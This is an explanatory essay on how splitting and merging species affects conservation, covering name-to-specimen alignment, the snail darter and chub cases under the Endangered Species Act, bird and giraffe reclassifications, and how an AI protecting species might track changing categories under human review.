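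Critics say that pluralism lets anything count as a species. Pluralists answer that a concept must meet certain standards, such as relying on assumptions that biologists can test. A harder problem is that, according to de Queiroz, species recognised under different concepts are often not comparable. An official who has to save as many species as possible needs a single count, and cannot sensibly add frog species identified by interbreeding to orchid species identified by distinctive traits. Matthew Barker also doubts that the types of lineage are as distinct as pluralists assume, since many interbreeding species and ecological species do not differ in ways that aid prediction or explanation.

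### Names, specimens and synonyms

Taxonomists can leave these arguments open partly because their rules for names do not depend on the outcome. *Names are not good enough*, a study of how botanists have classified some American grasses, describes two of the rules. The first ties every species name to a type specimen, usually a preserved plant or animal, so if a taxonomist splits a species, the part that includes the type keeps the name. Under the second, if a taxonomist merges two species, the merged species takes the older name.

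Taxonomists tie a species name to a specimen, much as words are tied to samples in Kripke's account, but they expect the specimen to determine only which species gets the name, not how many other animals belong to that species.

The grey mouse lemur, *Microcebus murinus*, is an example. The primatologist Colin Groves classified the primates for the 1993 and 2005 editions of *Mammal Species of the World*, a standard reference work. In 1993, Groves listed nine synonyms under *Microcebus murinus*, which were other published names whose specimens Groves placed in the same species. By 2005, Groves had made two of them, *griseorufus* and *myoxinus*, into separate species. The name *Microcebus murinus* stayed the same, but it now covered fewer animals. Readers can see which ones were removed by comparing the two lists of synonyms.

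A species name can mislead if readers don't compare how different classifications define it. *The taxonomic name resolution service*, a paper about a tool for standardising plant names, gives the example of the subalpine fir, *Abies lasiocarpa*. Under one classification it grows across the Pacific Northwest and the interior Rocky Mountains, and under another it grows only in the coastal ranges of British Columbia and Alaska. A forester told to protect the species in Colorado would have trees to protect only under the first classification.

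Some taxonomists therefore cite a name together with the publication whose definition of the group they are using. For example, they write "*Microcebus murinus* sec. Groves 1993", where "sec." is short for the Latin *secundum*, "according to". This removes an ambiguity that Franz and Sterner (2015) noticed in ordinary taxonomic writing, where the same name sometimes refers to a group of organisms in nature and sometimes to an author's account of that group.

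### Five ways for two groups to be related

Once each group has a label of this kind, taxonomists can state which one of five relations holds between any group in one classification and any group in another. The examples here come from *Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned* (Franz, Pier and colleagues, 2016), which compares Groves's two lists.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
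|---|---|---|
| Same | Both groups have the same members | *Mirza coquereli* in 2005 and *Microcebus coquereli* in 1993 |
| Included in | The first group is only part of the second | *Microcebus murinus* in 2005 and *Microcebus murinus* in 1993 |
| Includes | The second group is only part of the first | Primates in 2005 and Primates in 1993 |
| Overlaps | They share some members, and each has others of its own | The genus *Microcebus* in 2005 and in 1993 |
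| Disjoint | They share no members | *Microcebus tavaratra* in 2005 and *Microcebus murinus* in 1993 |

People supply some of these relations, and a program works out the rest. It assumes that every group has at least one member, that sibling groups in the same classification share no members, and that a larger group contains nothing beyond its subgroups. For example, Groves moved *coquereli*, one of the 1993 species of the genus *Microcebus*, into a separate genus, *Mirza*, so the old *Microcebus* has members that the new one lacks. The new *Microcebus* includes four species known from specimens that were not available in 1993, so it has members that the old one lacks. Both include the grey mouse lemur, so the two groups must overlap.

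Groves's 1993 list has 317 groups, from species up to the whole order of primates, and the 2005 list has 483. Franz and colleagues supplied 402 relations between groups in the two lists. From these, the program derived the relation for all 153,111 possible pairs without finding a contradiction.

The researchers then checked whether the names still referred to the same groups, using 300 pairs of groups at the same level that shared a name, a membership or both. In 203 pairs, both the name and the membership matched. In 78, the name was the same but the membership had changed, usually by becoming smaller, and in the other 19 the membership was the same but the name had changed. Nearly one name in three was therefore unreliable, even though Groves had written both lists, only 12 years apart.

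Names are less reliable over longer periods. *Names are not good enough* compares eleven classifications of a group of grasses in the eastern United States, published between 1889 and 2015. Across twelve pairwise comparisons, the names correctly indicated whether groups were the same or different in 77 of 127 cases, or about 61%. *Andropogon virginicus*, the only name used in all eleven classifications, had six different meanings. Seven groups appear in both the 1889 and 2015 classifications, but each has a different name in 2015, so someone who carried an instruction forward from 1889 by name alone would have lost track of all seven.

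Franz and colleagues stress that the relations given to the program depend on how people interpret the evidence, and that other experts might supply different ones. Of the 143 species that Groves added in 2005, they judged that 119 came from redrawing the boundaries of known species and 24 from newly discovered animals. They treated those 24 as outside the 1993 group "Primates" because they had not yet been discovered. This choice has a large effect, since it is why the table shows the order of primates growing between the two lists.

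They acknowledge that this is odd in one way, since Groves would surely have called the new mouse lemurs primates if he had seen them in 1993. A definition by shared features, such as the bony structure of the middle ear, would include the new animals and leave the meaning of "Primates" unchanged. *Descriptions of four new species of Minyomerus*, a paper on weevils, takes this approach. The genus had 17 species in an earlier classification and gains four more, but its authors treat the old and new genus as the same because the new species fit the earlier description.

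Both methods are consistent, but they lead to different readings of an instruction to protect primates. The 24 new species are protected if the instruction covers whatever fits the description, but not if it covers only the 1993 members. Most people who care about primates would want the first reading, but they can't leave that choice to the program.

### Finding shared specimens automatically

It takes experts a long time to supply hundreds of relations by hand. In *A scalable exemplar-based method for aligning biological taxonomies*, Rees, Franz and Sterner (2026) estimate them from type specimens. Their software uses accepted names and synonyms to look for specimens that it can place in both classifications. It proposes that two groups are the same if they contain the same specimens, and that one group includes another if it contains all of the other's specimens and more. A shared specimen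 connects the two classifications directly, which is the kind of information that de Blanc's score left out.

Rees and colleagues used software to compare two checklists of the world's mammals in under 30 seconds. It found 5,175 pairs of species with the same membership and 954 pairs in which one species included or overlapped the other. It could not relate another 1,187 species to any species in the other list. The researchers did not measure how accurate the results were. The method can also miss a relationship when a taxonomist splits a species and gives one part a brand-new name, because the older checklist has no synonym that shows where the new type specimen belongs.

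The method worked well for the North American deer mouse, *Peromyscus maniculatus*, because people had named so many varieties of it. The newer checklist splits the older one's single species into four. This matters for public health because scientists often describe *Peromyscus maniculatus* as the main carrier of Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus that can kill people. After the split, that name covers only mice in the eastern United States. The mice in the south-western region where a major outbreak occurred in the 1990s are now *Peromyscus sonoriensis*, so an official who kept monitoring *Peromyscus maniculatus* by name would miss them.

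### Splitting a species on iNaturalist

Old records are another problem, because the people who made them did not know that biologists would later divide the species. iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify observations of wild organisms, has a procedure for this. Its example is a species that lives on both sides of a river, until a new classification makes the eastern population a separate species.

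A volunteer first drafts the split and gives each resulting species an atlas, which is a list of the places where it lives. The site can then show how the split would affect existing identifications. If an observation comes from a place in only one atlas, its identification changes to that species, or stays the same if that species has kept the old name. If the place is in more than one atlas or in none, the identification moves up to the nearest common ancestor of the resulting species, which is often their genus. If any of the resulting species has no atlas, every identification moves up to that ancestor.

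iNaturalist warns that splits "can be destructive" and advises volunteers to ask others about anything they are unsure of before going ahead. Afterwards, the volunteer posts links to the observations that lost their species, so that other users can look at the photographs and identify them again.

The procedure gives up some detail to avoid guessing. It can still make mistakes, because it relies on location instead of looking at the animal. It would label a western frog that had strayed across the river as an eastern one. But the photograph is still there, so anyone who knows the frogs can correct the identification.

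The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which combines records from museums and many other sources, also falls back to a broader category. It fits all its records into a single master classification, built from more than 50 sources. If a species name matches nothing in the classification, GBIF lists the record under the next level up and leaves the species blank. Users can still download the original identification.

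Franz and Sterner (2018), in *To increase trust, change the social design behind aggregated biodiversity data*, object to GBIF's master classification. When its sources conflict, GBIF has to choose between them, and the result may match no expert's view, which they call "a synthesis nobody believes in". They also object that no one is accountable for the classification, since GBIF tends to refer complaints about data to the museums that supplied the data, and the museums did not write the classification. These problems can affect conservation. A study of East African chameleons found that 99.9% of the GBIF records it examined used outdated taxonomy, which would have led to unsuitable threat ratings for eight groups.

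### What an AI could borrow

An AI responsible for protecting a species could use several of these tools, though nobody designed them for an AI's goals. Suppose that in 2000 someone told it to protect *Microcebus murinus*. If it had stored only the name, it would have stopped protecting two groups of lemurs when Groves published the 2005 list. If it had stored "*Microcebus murinus* sec. Groves 1993", it could look up how the lists relate and find that its instruction now covers three species.

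The AI would also be able to use the relations to recognize when a simple transfer fails. Franz and colleagues note that four of the five clearly show how to combine data, while overlap is the most troublesome. An instruction to protect the genus *Microcebus* involves overlap. Following the new meaning would drop Coquerel's mouse lemur, and keeping the old membership would leave out four new species. An AI that noticed this could ask what its designers wanted, including how to divide a limited budget among the groups.

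An AI that falls back to a broader category needs to take more care with instructions than with records. If it cannot tell which of two species of deer mouse it has found, it can truthfully record the genus. If only one of the species is protected, it can safely treat both as protected. But if it has permission to trap only one, extending that permission to the whole genus might lead it to trap the wrong one, so it should trap neither until it can tell them apart.

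Other parts of the system depend on people who can disagree. An AI could store a mapping between old and new categories, but somebody has to judge whether the mapping is right. Franz and Sterner argue that trust depends both on how accurate the data are and on how someone responds when others find a mistake. If an AI revised its own categories, wrote the mapping and then acted on it, there might be nobody to notice an error. Asking several copies of the same AI would help less than asking independent experts, because the copies would probably miss the same errors.

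Groves published the reclassification that led to most of the changes between the two primate lists, so other primatologists could examine it and reject parts of it. They still disagree about the boundaries of many primate species, but by citing a name together with its source, they can tell which animals each of them means.

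## The snail darter and the chub: protected animals merged into other species

Primatologists can debate lemur species boundaries for decades, but officials enforcing a conservation law have to decide whether it covers a particular animal. That gets difficult when biologists merge a protected species into a more common one. The best-known American case concerns the snail darter, a brown fish about three inches long that once delayed the completion of a dam.

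In 1967, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. It planned to turn more than 30 miles of shallow, fast-flowing river into a deep reservoir that would attract development and recreation. Local farmers opposed the dam, as did the Cherokee, whose ancestral sites it would flood. In August 1973, David Etnier, a zoologist at the University of Tennessee, was snorkelling near the dam site when he found a fish he had never seen before. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Tiny, ‘Endangered’ Fish Delayed a Dam’s Construction in the 1970s*, he reportedly told a local, "Here's a little fish that might save your farm."

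Four months later, Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies to jeopardise an endangered species or destroy habitat that the government has declared critical to it. Opponents of the dam asked the government to list the snail darter as endangered, which it did in October 1975. The official notice called the fish "genetically distinct and reproductively isolated from other fishes", although biologists at the time told darters apart mainly by their appearance.

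The dam's opponents then sued. According to the ruling in *TVA v. Hill*, reproduced on the legal website Justia, a district judge found that closing the dam would probably threaten the darter's existence, but refused to stop a project that was about 80% complete. Stopping it would have wasted some $53 million of the $78 million already spent. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1978, holding that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost" and that judges had neither the expertise nor the authority to strike a different balance.

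The victory lasted until 1979, when Congress exempted the dam from the Act through a clause attached to a spending bill. The reservoir then filled. According to a species account by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, the dam destroyed all of the darter's critical habitat.

The fish survived elsewhere. TVA had been moving darters to other rivers since 1975, and the transplants to the Hiwassee and Holston rivers succeeded. Surveyors also found previously unknown populations. The government changed the darter's status from endangered to threatened in 1984 and took it off the list in 2022. Loller (2022), in *Snail Darter, Focus Of Epic Conservation Fight, Is Recovered*, reports that those who petitioned for the delisting included Jim Williams, the biologist who listed the fish, and Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who had sued to protect it.

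The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Removing the Snail Darter From the List of Endangered and Threatened Wildlife* (2022) explains that officials can remove a species because it is extinct, because it has recovered, or because the original data were wrong. They removed the snail darter because it had recovered. Less than three years later, a genetic study suggested that the original data might also have been wrong.

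### Comparing the darter with its relatives

In 2015, Jeffrey Simmons, a biologist who had worked for TVA, thought he saw a snail darter near the border of Mississippi and Alabama, far from its known range. The sighting led Ava Ghezelayagh, Thomas Near and colleagues to compare the fish with its closest relative, the stargazing darter, which lives hundreds of miles away in rivers such as the White and the Ouachita in Arkansas.

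Near's laboratory began with mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit from their mothers. Some snail darters and stargazing darters had identical sequences, which Near had never seen in two supposedly separate species. Yale Scientific's *Little Fish, Big Dam* (2025) reports that Near hesitated to publish because the finding would damage the reputation of Etnier, his former mentor. Before publishing, the team collected much more DNA data from across the genome.

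Unikowsky's *Trust the ichthyologists* describes the resulting paper in detail. The team analysed DNA from 249 snail darters and 81 stargazing darters, and found three lineages. One contained all the snail darters, another the stargazing darters from the White River, and the third those from the Ouachita. The differences were small, and the two groups of stargazing darters were about as different from each other as either was from the snail darter. It would therefore be inconsistent to call the snail darter a separate species because of its DNA while treating the other two groups as one species.

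This comparison alone cannot determine whether there is one species or three. The team therefore used 12 sets of closely related darters, nearly all of them pairs, as a standard. Biologists already treated the members of each set as separate species, and in every set they differed from one another much more than the snail darter differed from the stargazing darter. The team concluded that the snail darter was a population of the stargazing darter, *Percina uranidea*, which has the older name.

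The researchers also counted scales and fin rays, the thin rods that support a fin. Etnier had found that most snail darters had 12 rays in the anal fin and most stargazing darters had 11. In the larger new sample, 11 was the most common number for both, although snail darters still tended to have slightly more. The team combined the counts into a single measure of how different two kinds of fish were. Jabberwocking's *Did the snail darter never really exist?*, a blog post that quotes the paper, gives this measure as 0.15 for the snail darter and the stargazing darter. It was 0.31 and 0.34 for two of the accepted pairs.

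Etnier had relied on more than counts. He wrote that the snail darter had a wider body, shorter paired fins and broader dark patches across its back, and that its breeding males had a different pattern of small bumps. Bennett (2025), writing in a graduate newsletter, objects that the new study did not measure body shape. The team's data files, released as *Data from: Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon* (2025), support the objection, since their tables of physical traits list counts of scales, spines and rays but no fin lengths or body widths. Plater also thinks the study left out physiological differences that could make the snail darter a separate species.

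Because of these omissions, the study did not test most of Etnier's reasons. They weaken its genetic argument less, because populations of one species can also differ in shape. A more basic problem is that the standard comes from taxonomists' earlier decisions. If taxonomists had split darters more readily, some of the reference pairs might have been as similar as these two. A biologist who counts every separately evolving lineage as a species could accept all the team's data and still recognise three species. In Legal Planet's *What is a species?* (2025), the law professor Eric Biber adds that a standard based on other darters may not be the one society wants to use when deciding what to protect.

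Near also questioned the motives behind the original classification. According to Montana Public Radio's *The Darter and the … Other Darter*, he called it probably the most famous example of people deciding that a species "should be distinct" because of the consequences for conservation. The history only partly supports this. Etnier knew that the fish might stop the dam, but a panel from the Smithsonian Institution checked his description before publication. The Center for Biological Diversity (2025), a conservation group that defends the listing, says that even an ichthyologist hired by TVA did not dispute it. According to the new paper, nobody had questioned the distinction since 1976.

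### What the Act means by "species"

The Endangered Species Act uses "species" in a wider sense than biologists do. It now defines the word to include any subspecies of animal or plant, and any "distinct population segment" of a vertebrate species whose members interbreed. If biologists merge a rare fish into a common one, officials may still be able to protect it as a subspecies or a distinct population segment. The grizzly bear, for instance, is protected although it is a subspecies of the brown bear. The study therefore does not support news reports suggesting that the Supreme Court had stopped a dam for a fish that did not exist.

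A population segment has to be discrete, meaning separate from the rest of its species, and significant to that species. Plater argues that the snail darter "very clearly" qualifies because it lives 700 miles from the rest of its species. The distance helps show that the darter is discrete, but it must also be significant. The study took no position on whether the darter was distinctive enough to qualify as a subspecies or a population segment.

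The Center for Biological Diversity objects that the study applied the wrong version of the law. Congress added distinct population segments in 1978, after the darter was listed. The original Act covered subspecies and any other group of animals of the same species "in common spatial arrangement that interbreed when mature". The darters of the Tennessee River seem to fit that description. A Fish and Wildlife Service official quoted in *TVA v. Hill* also said that the Act covered every species, subspecies and population needing protection. The Center adds that officials can list a whole species if it is in danger in "a significant portion of its range", and that the Tennessee River might have counted as one.

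These are good reasons to think the government could have protected the fish even if Etnier had called it a population, but they do not show that it would have. Officials would have had to defend protecting one population of a fish that also lived in other states, and TVA would have had another argument against them.

The wider definition includes population segments only for vertebrates, so the snails that the darter eats could not qualify as one. If biologists merged a rare snail into a common species, the rare snail could qualify only if it were a recognised subspecies or if the merged species as a whole were in enough danger. The Center counts 21 listings that the government has removed since 1973 because new evidence showed that the animal or plant was not a valid species or was part of a more common one.

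When taxonomists merge a protected species into another, its animals may lose their protection even if they qualify as a distinct population segment. To keep them protected, officials have to identify the population as a segment, assess the threats to it and defend the result.

How much protection a listed animal gets also depends on what counts as harm. The Act forbids people to "harm" listed animals, and in 1978 the government's definition included damage to their habitat. *Native nations sue over Endangered Species Act changes* (Smith, 2026) reports on a lawsuit over the Trump administration's new interpretation of the word.

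### Three chub become one

The snail darter was already off the list when Ghezelayagh and colleagues published their study, so officials had no decision to make about it. They did have to decide what to do about three fish in the Colorado River Basin: the roundtail chub, the headwater chub and the Gila chub.

The three chub are hard to tell apart. The headwater chub may be a little chubbier than the roundtail, and the Gila chub darker and chubbier still. A study by Arizona's wildlife department found that observers identified them correctly only 54% of the time. Guessing would have given about 33% if the three had been equally common in the test. In 2015 the department asked a committee of two scientific societies to review the classification. The committee announced in September 2016 that all three were roundtail chub. Its chair, Larry Page, said that they bred with one another, that their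 physical differences were subtle, and that no genetic markers justified separate names.

High Country News reported the objections of Tom Dowling, who had studied these fish since 1988. Over millions of years, movements of the Earth's crust separated the populations and then brought them together again before they lost the ability to interbreed. Dowling feared that treating them as one species would ignore their different lineages and reduce their genetic diversity. He and two other ichthyologists wrote to the Fish and Wildlife Service that no evidence from the previous eight years contradicted the case for three species, and that the committee had relied partly on two unpublished studies.

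The 54% figure does not settle this disagreement, because lineages can have separate histories even if people can't distinguish them by eye. It does show that people in the field could not reliably apply the old categories, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to enforce different rules for each fish. Genetic tests could still identify the lineages, but they would cost more.

When the committee announced the merger, only the Gila chub was on the endangered list. It had been listed since 2005 and occupied only 15% of its historic range. In the same year, the Service had found that the other two chub merited protection, but it had not made a final decision, and it postponed that decision by six months because of the merger. The Gila chub stayed on the list, but in April 2017 the Service withdrew its proposals to list the headwater chub and the roundtail chub of the lower Colorado basin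 because it no longer considered either one a species as the Act defines it.

The merger therefore left one part of the new species with federal protection and the rest without it. This difference had little to do with how much danger each group was in. A fish already on the list stays there until it is formally removed, but a fish still waiting to be listed can lose its place as soon as its category disappears. The other fish still had some protection, because the state had agreements to conserve all three and said it would keep track of the separate lineages.

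### Subspecies that nobody has tested

When a protected animal is merged into another species, its protection often depends on whether it counts as a subspecies, and biologists agree even less about what a subspecies is than about what a species is. Haig, Beever and colleagues (2006), in *Taxonomic considerations in listing subspecies under the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, found that about a quarter of the animals and plants listed under the Act were subspecies. They found no standard criteria for subspecies in taxonomic publications or in the work of professional societies. They proposed that a subspecies living apart from its relatives should have to meet at least the two tests for population segments.

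Zink and Klicka, in *The Taxonomic Basis of Subspecies Listed as Threatened and Endangered*, checked more than 170 listed subspecies against later research. They judged about a third valid and a third invalid, and nobody had tested the rest by modern methods. Taxonomists had named most of the listed subspecies long before genetic analysis was possible, including 137 before 1953.

Some of the original descriptions rested on very little evidence. A taxonomist named the white-tailed deer of the Columbia River area from a single animal, which the hunter who shot it later ate. Researchers who examined a listed subspecies of kangaroo rat, *Dipodomys heermanni morroensis*, found no genetic or physical differences that set it apart. The northern spotted owl, by contrast, is genetically distinct from the California spotted owl, and the two interbreed only in a narrow zone where their ranges meet.

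The finding that a third are invalid depends on Zink and Klicka's standard that a subspecies should be a discrete group with its own evolutionary history. Other biologists expect subspecies to have blurred edges, because neighbouring populations still interbreed or have only recently stopped. On that view, gradual variation alone would not disqualify a subspecies. Zink and Klicka reply that such variation could be divided in thousands of arbitrary ways, and that conservation money is limited.

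They recommend that the government re-examine the listed subspecies and test any new candidate before listing it. This would correct some old mistakes, but testing can also introduce new ones. Biber describes a study from about two decades ago that found a protected mouse in Colorado and Wyoming too similar to its relatives to deserve listing, which he considers an example of statistical error. A small or unrepresentative sample can fail to reveal a real difference, and if officials treat that failure as proof that two groups are the same, they may remove protection from an animal that needs it.

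### Was it a mistake to protect the darter?

Suppose that someone had told an AI in 1975 to protect the snail darter, and that the AI later read the 2025 study and accepted it. The AI could not tell from the study alone whether to stop. It would also have to know what the person had valued, and people on the same side of the Tellico case valued different things. (None of the sources on the darter discusses AI, so this comparison is an inference.)

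Some people valued the species itself and wanted to keep a kind of fish that lived nowhere else from disappearing. If the study is right, that reason for the listing was mistaken, because the stargazing darter would have survived in other rivers whatever happened in Tennessee. Officials also wrongly believed that the fish lived only in the stretch of river that the dam would flood. By 1983 surveyors had found natural populations elsewhere, so the dam probably would not have wiped out the snail darter even if it had been a separate species.

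Both beliefs were reasonable in the 1970s. TVA, which had a strong incentive to find more snail darters, had searched more than 60 watercourses without success. The officials could not have done the genetic analysis, and extinction would have been irreversible. The Supreme Court noted that Congress had described its policy as "institutionalized caution", and a cautious policy will sometimes protect things that turn out not to need it. For someone who cared only about species, protecting the darter was a sensible decision based on false information. An AI with that goal should accept the correction and use its resources for other species.

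Other people might have valued the local population, perhaps for its genetic variety or simply because it belonged to the river, and the study gives them no reason to change their minds. Biologists once estimated that 10,000 to 15,000 darters lived in the Little Tennessee, and those fish were the same animals under either name. Protecting them was not a mistake, but it did not save them there. When the government announced the darter's recovery in 2022, it counted darters in seven reservoirs and 12 tributaries but said they had disappeared from the main channel of the Little Tennessee.

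Whether the population survived depends on what made it valuable. Its descendants live in the Hiwassee and the Holston, and have probably spread from there into two other rivers, so someone who cared about the lineage can regard the transplants as a success. But anyone who wanted darters in the Little Tennessee lost them in 1979, and revising the species list could not have brought them back.

For many of the dam's opponents, the fish was mainly a way to save the river and its valley. The reservoir threatened farmland, a trout stream and the sites of Cherokee towns, including Tanasi, after which Etnier named the fish *Percina tanasi*. The Center for Biological Diversity says that TVA eventually flooded 300 family farms and that a special panel had unanimously found the dam to be an economic mistake. Biber cites a similar analysis that concluded abandoning the dam would have been better, even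 counting the money already spent.

Whether the darter was a species or a population has no bearing on whether the valley was worth more than the reservoir in 1978. The DNA study matters to people who valued the river, but only because they had relied on the fish to protect it. They had good reason to rely on it, since an earlier lawsuit under a different environmental law had delayed the dam for only 21 months. But this made their case seem to depend on a classification that later biologists might revise. In 2025, Senator Tom Cotton said that a zoologist had "basically made up" the species to stop the dam.

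Protecting the fish was also a weak way to protect the river, even while the fish's classification was still secure. TVA argued throughout the dispute that it could move the darters and finish the dam, which might save the species but would destroy the valley. The Supreme Court left the dam's costs and benefits to the government and Congress, and did not rule that the river was worth keeping. Congress could therefore allow the flooding without disputing anything Etnier had said about the fish.

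## Birds and giraffes: what happens to a count when species are split

Animals can lose their protection when species are merged, as some of the chub did, but taxonomists now split species more often than they merge them. The number of recognised mammal species rose from 4,629 in 1993 to 6,495 in 2018, mostly because of splits, according to *Species splitting increases estimates of evolutionary history at risk* (Robuchon, Faith and colleagues, 2019). Someone who wants to save as many species as possible therefore has more to save, although most of the additions were previously counted as part of other species.

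### A tenth more birds

Two ornithologists, del Hoyo and Collar, revised the classification of all birds in 2014 and 2016, providing a large test of how splitting species affects conservation priorities. They scored how much populations differed in traits such as plumage and size, and reviewed the published research. They split 809 species into 1,925. The red-bellied pitta of South-East Asia, for example, became twelve species. They also merged 156 species into 78. With 35 species new to science and 9,083 left unchanged, the total rose from 10,048 to 11,121. IUCN uses this classification for its Red List.

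In *The implications for conservation of a major taxonomic revision of the world's birds*, Simkins, Buchanan and colleagues (2020) compared the Red List categories of these groups. Their statistical model ranked the categories from Least Concern to Critically Endangered without assuming equal steps between them, and allowed for related birds facing similar risks. On average, species made by splitting were in less danger than species that the revision had left alone. The researchers had expected the split species to be in more danger than others, because each has a smaller range and population than its "parent", the species it came from.

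The likely explanation is that taxonomists had mostly split widespread, safe species. Among perching birds, the only ones with suitable records, the parent species had been safer than unrevised species by 1.25 on the model's scale. Across all birds, the species created by splitting were safer by only 0.31. These figures come from different models and samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that splitting did raise the risk per species. The average risk for all birds hardly moved because 1,925 fairly safe species had replaced 809 very safe ones. It rose significantly only when the researchers included the 35 newly discovered birds, which tended to be rare.

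Garnett and Thomson (2020) asked in the title of a reply whether the result was "simply serendipity". The result could well differ in a group where taxonomists mainly split rare species, and Simkins and colleagues do not assume it would hold for other groups. Individual species also depart from the average. American Bird Conservancy's *Split Decisions* cites Bicknell's thrush, which IUCN rated Vulnerable as soon as taxonomists separated it from the common grey-cheeked thrush.

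The proportion of split species that are threatened also depends on which species are counted. The Ecologist's *A quarter of 361 newly-recognised birds are 'threatened'* reports a much higher proportion than Simkins and colleagues, who classed 187 of 1,894 split species as threatened, or about 10%. Their figure includes the part of each old species that kept its name, which is often the common part. If the 361 birds were only those with new names, that would explain some of the difference. For example, splitting Bicknell's thrush from the grey-cheeked thrush gives one threatened species out of one if only the new name is counted, and one out of two if both birds are.

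### Better coverage without new reserves

Simkins and colleagues also laid maps of protected areas over the birds' breeding ranges. Protected areas covered about 19% of the average split species' range, almost the same as for its parent. For threatened split species the average was about 25%, nearly four percentage points more than for their parents.

That improvement did not require protecting more land. Suppose a bird's range covers 1,000 square kilometres, of which 100 are protected, or 10%. Taxonomists then split the bird into an island species, with 40 of its 100 square kilometres protected, and a mainland species, with 60 of its 900 protected. Coverage is 40% for the first and about 7% for the second, so a manager whose target was average coverage could report a rise from 10% to 23%.

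Splitting a species can also reveal gaps in protection. Of the 187 threatened split species, 84 had less than a tenth of their range in protected areas and 21 had none. The researchers found clusters of poorly protected species in Java, the Philippines and Amazonia, and recommended new reserves there. These birds were poorly protected before the revision too, but anyone checking coverage by species would have seen only the figure for the parent species.

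### Cases where a new classification helped or harmed

A change on a threatened species list doesn't necessarily change what people do for the animals. For *The impact of taxonomic change on conservation*, Morrison, Lohr and colleagues (2009) therefore looked for cases in which a new classification had affected monitoring or research funding. They searched government lists and scientific journals and wrote to experts. Conservation efforts increased in seven of the 20 cases in their table, stayed the same in eight and decreased in five.

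All seven helpful changes divided a group more finely. Ornithologists recognised the California gnatcatcher as a species in 1881, merged it into a more common species in 1926 and separated it again in 1989. It then received more habitat protection and better monitoring. The harmful changes included merging the Idaho springsnail into a more widespread species and finding that Lloyd's hedgehog cactus was a hybrid.

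The most serious case was the dusky seaside sparrow of Florida. Ornithologists merged it into the common seaside sparrow in 1973, and by 1990 it was extinct. Morrison and colleagues count it as the only case they found of a species that was merged into another and then went extinct. However, the bird was also losing its salt marshes, and US law can protect subspecies, so it is hard to say how much the merger contributed.

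In the eight cases without an effect, people often had another reason to protect the animals. Genetic studies cast doubt on whether the polar bear and the green turtle were separate species, but both were popular and conservationists kept protecting them. Taxonomists raised the Galápagos sea lion to the rank of species, but it gained no extra protection because it already lived in a protected archipelago.

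The counts do not show how often reclassification matters, because the researchers looked for cases where it did. They also measured effort, such as monitoring, which does not always help more animals survive. If the budget is fixed, spending more on a newly separated frog species may mean spending less on another species that needs the money just as much.

### One giraffe becomes four

IUCN's specialists recognised four species of giraffe in August 2025: the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes. IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)* (2025) draws on genetic evidence, anatomy and geography. Mongabay's *Giraffe is now officially four species* notes that IUCN last rated giraffes in 2016, when it treated them as one species and listed it as Vulnerable. IUCN had not yet rated the four species separately when the change was announced. Giraffe Conservation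 Foundation's *4 giraffe species recognized in historic IUCN decision* reports preliminary findings that three of the four may qualify as threatened.

If those ratings are confirmed, the number of threatened giraffe species will rise from one to three, but the number of giraffes in threatened species will fall, because the fourth species will not be rated as threatened. Whether or not any giraffes had died, an AI that counted threatened species would conclude that things had got worse, and one that counted animals in threatened species would conclude that they had improved.

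The old classification already allowed for differences between populations. San Diego Zoo's *As the World's Giraffe Population Continues to Drop* lists separate Red List ratings for subspecies, from Critically Endangered for the Kordofan and Nubian giraffes to Least Concern for the Angolan giraffe. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had also proposed separate listings in 2024, before IUCN recognised the four species. Born Free USA's *Celebrating Historic Wins for Wildlife at CITES CoP20* (2025) reports that in late 2025 governments rejected an attempt to remove giraffes' international trade protection in eight African countries.

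In 2021, IUCN rated African savanna and forest elephants separately and gave both a worse rating than they had shared as one species. It also reported that savanna elephants had declined by at least 60% over 50 years and forest elephants by more than 86% over 31 years, using a new statistical model that combined decades of surveys. The worse ratings therefore reflect real declines and better estimates as well as the split.

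### Two species become three

In a hypothetical example, species A and B diverged 10 million years ago, so each sits at the end of a branch 10 million years long on the evolutionary tree. Taxonomists then divide A into two species that diverged 1 million years ago. The number of species rises from two to three, but the total branch length only from 20 million years to 21 million, because the two new species share all but the last million years of their history.

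Total branch length is a measure of phylogenetic diversity, which Daniel Faith proposed in 1992 as a way to value species by their evolutionary history. The idea is that species with a long separate history tend to have more features found nowhere else. Losing one of two near-identical species therefore matters less than losing the only survivor of an ancient line.

Now suppose that A had a 0.1 chance of extinction, and that assessors give each half a 0.3 chance, with the two extinctions independent. B's risk stays the same, so it can be left out. The expected number of species lost rises from 0.1 to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The expected loss of branch length was 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 million years. After the split, the shared 9 million years are lost only if both halves die out, so the expected loss is

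9 × (0.3 × 0.3) + 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.41 million years.

These results reflect both the new labels and a new estimate of risk. The chance that all of A's animals die out was 0.1 and is now 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the assessors have become slightly more optimistic about A as a whole. Robuchon and colleagues separate the two effects by requiring the risks of the halves to multiply to the old risk, p(A) = p(A₁) × p(A₂). If the halves are equally at risk, each must have a risk of √0.1, or about 0.316.

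| | Risk for each half | Risk of losing all of A | Expected species lost | Expected branch length lost (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is one species | 0.316 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| A is two species, same risks | 0.316 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| A is two species, new risks | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 1.41 |

The animals' prospects are the same in the first two rows, so relabelling accounts for the whole increase in both measures. The new risk estimates then reduce that increase a little. There is a 43% chance that exactly one half of A will die out. Under the old classification, that would count as losing no species, because A would survive in the other half. Under the new one, it counts as losing one.

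The size of the effect depends on whether the halves would die out together. If they were certain to share a fate, each would have a risk of 0.1, and relabelling would raise the expected loss only to 0.2 species and 1.1 million years. Robuchon and colleagues warn that related species often face the same threats. Demand for horn, for instance, threatens all rhinos.

### Where branch length is still sensitive

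Robuchon and colleagues studied two measures, assuming independent extinctions in their main calculations. One is the expected loss of branch length, as in the example. If the halves diverged θ million years ago, a split that leaves p(A) unchanged raises this loss by

θ × [p(A₁) + p(A₂) − p(A₁)p(A₂)].

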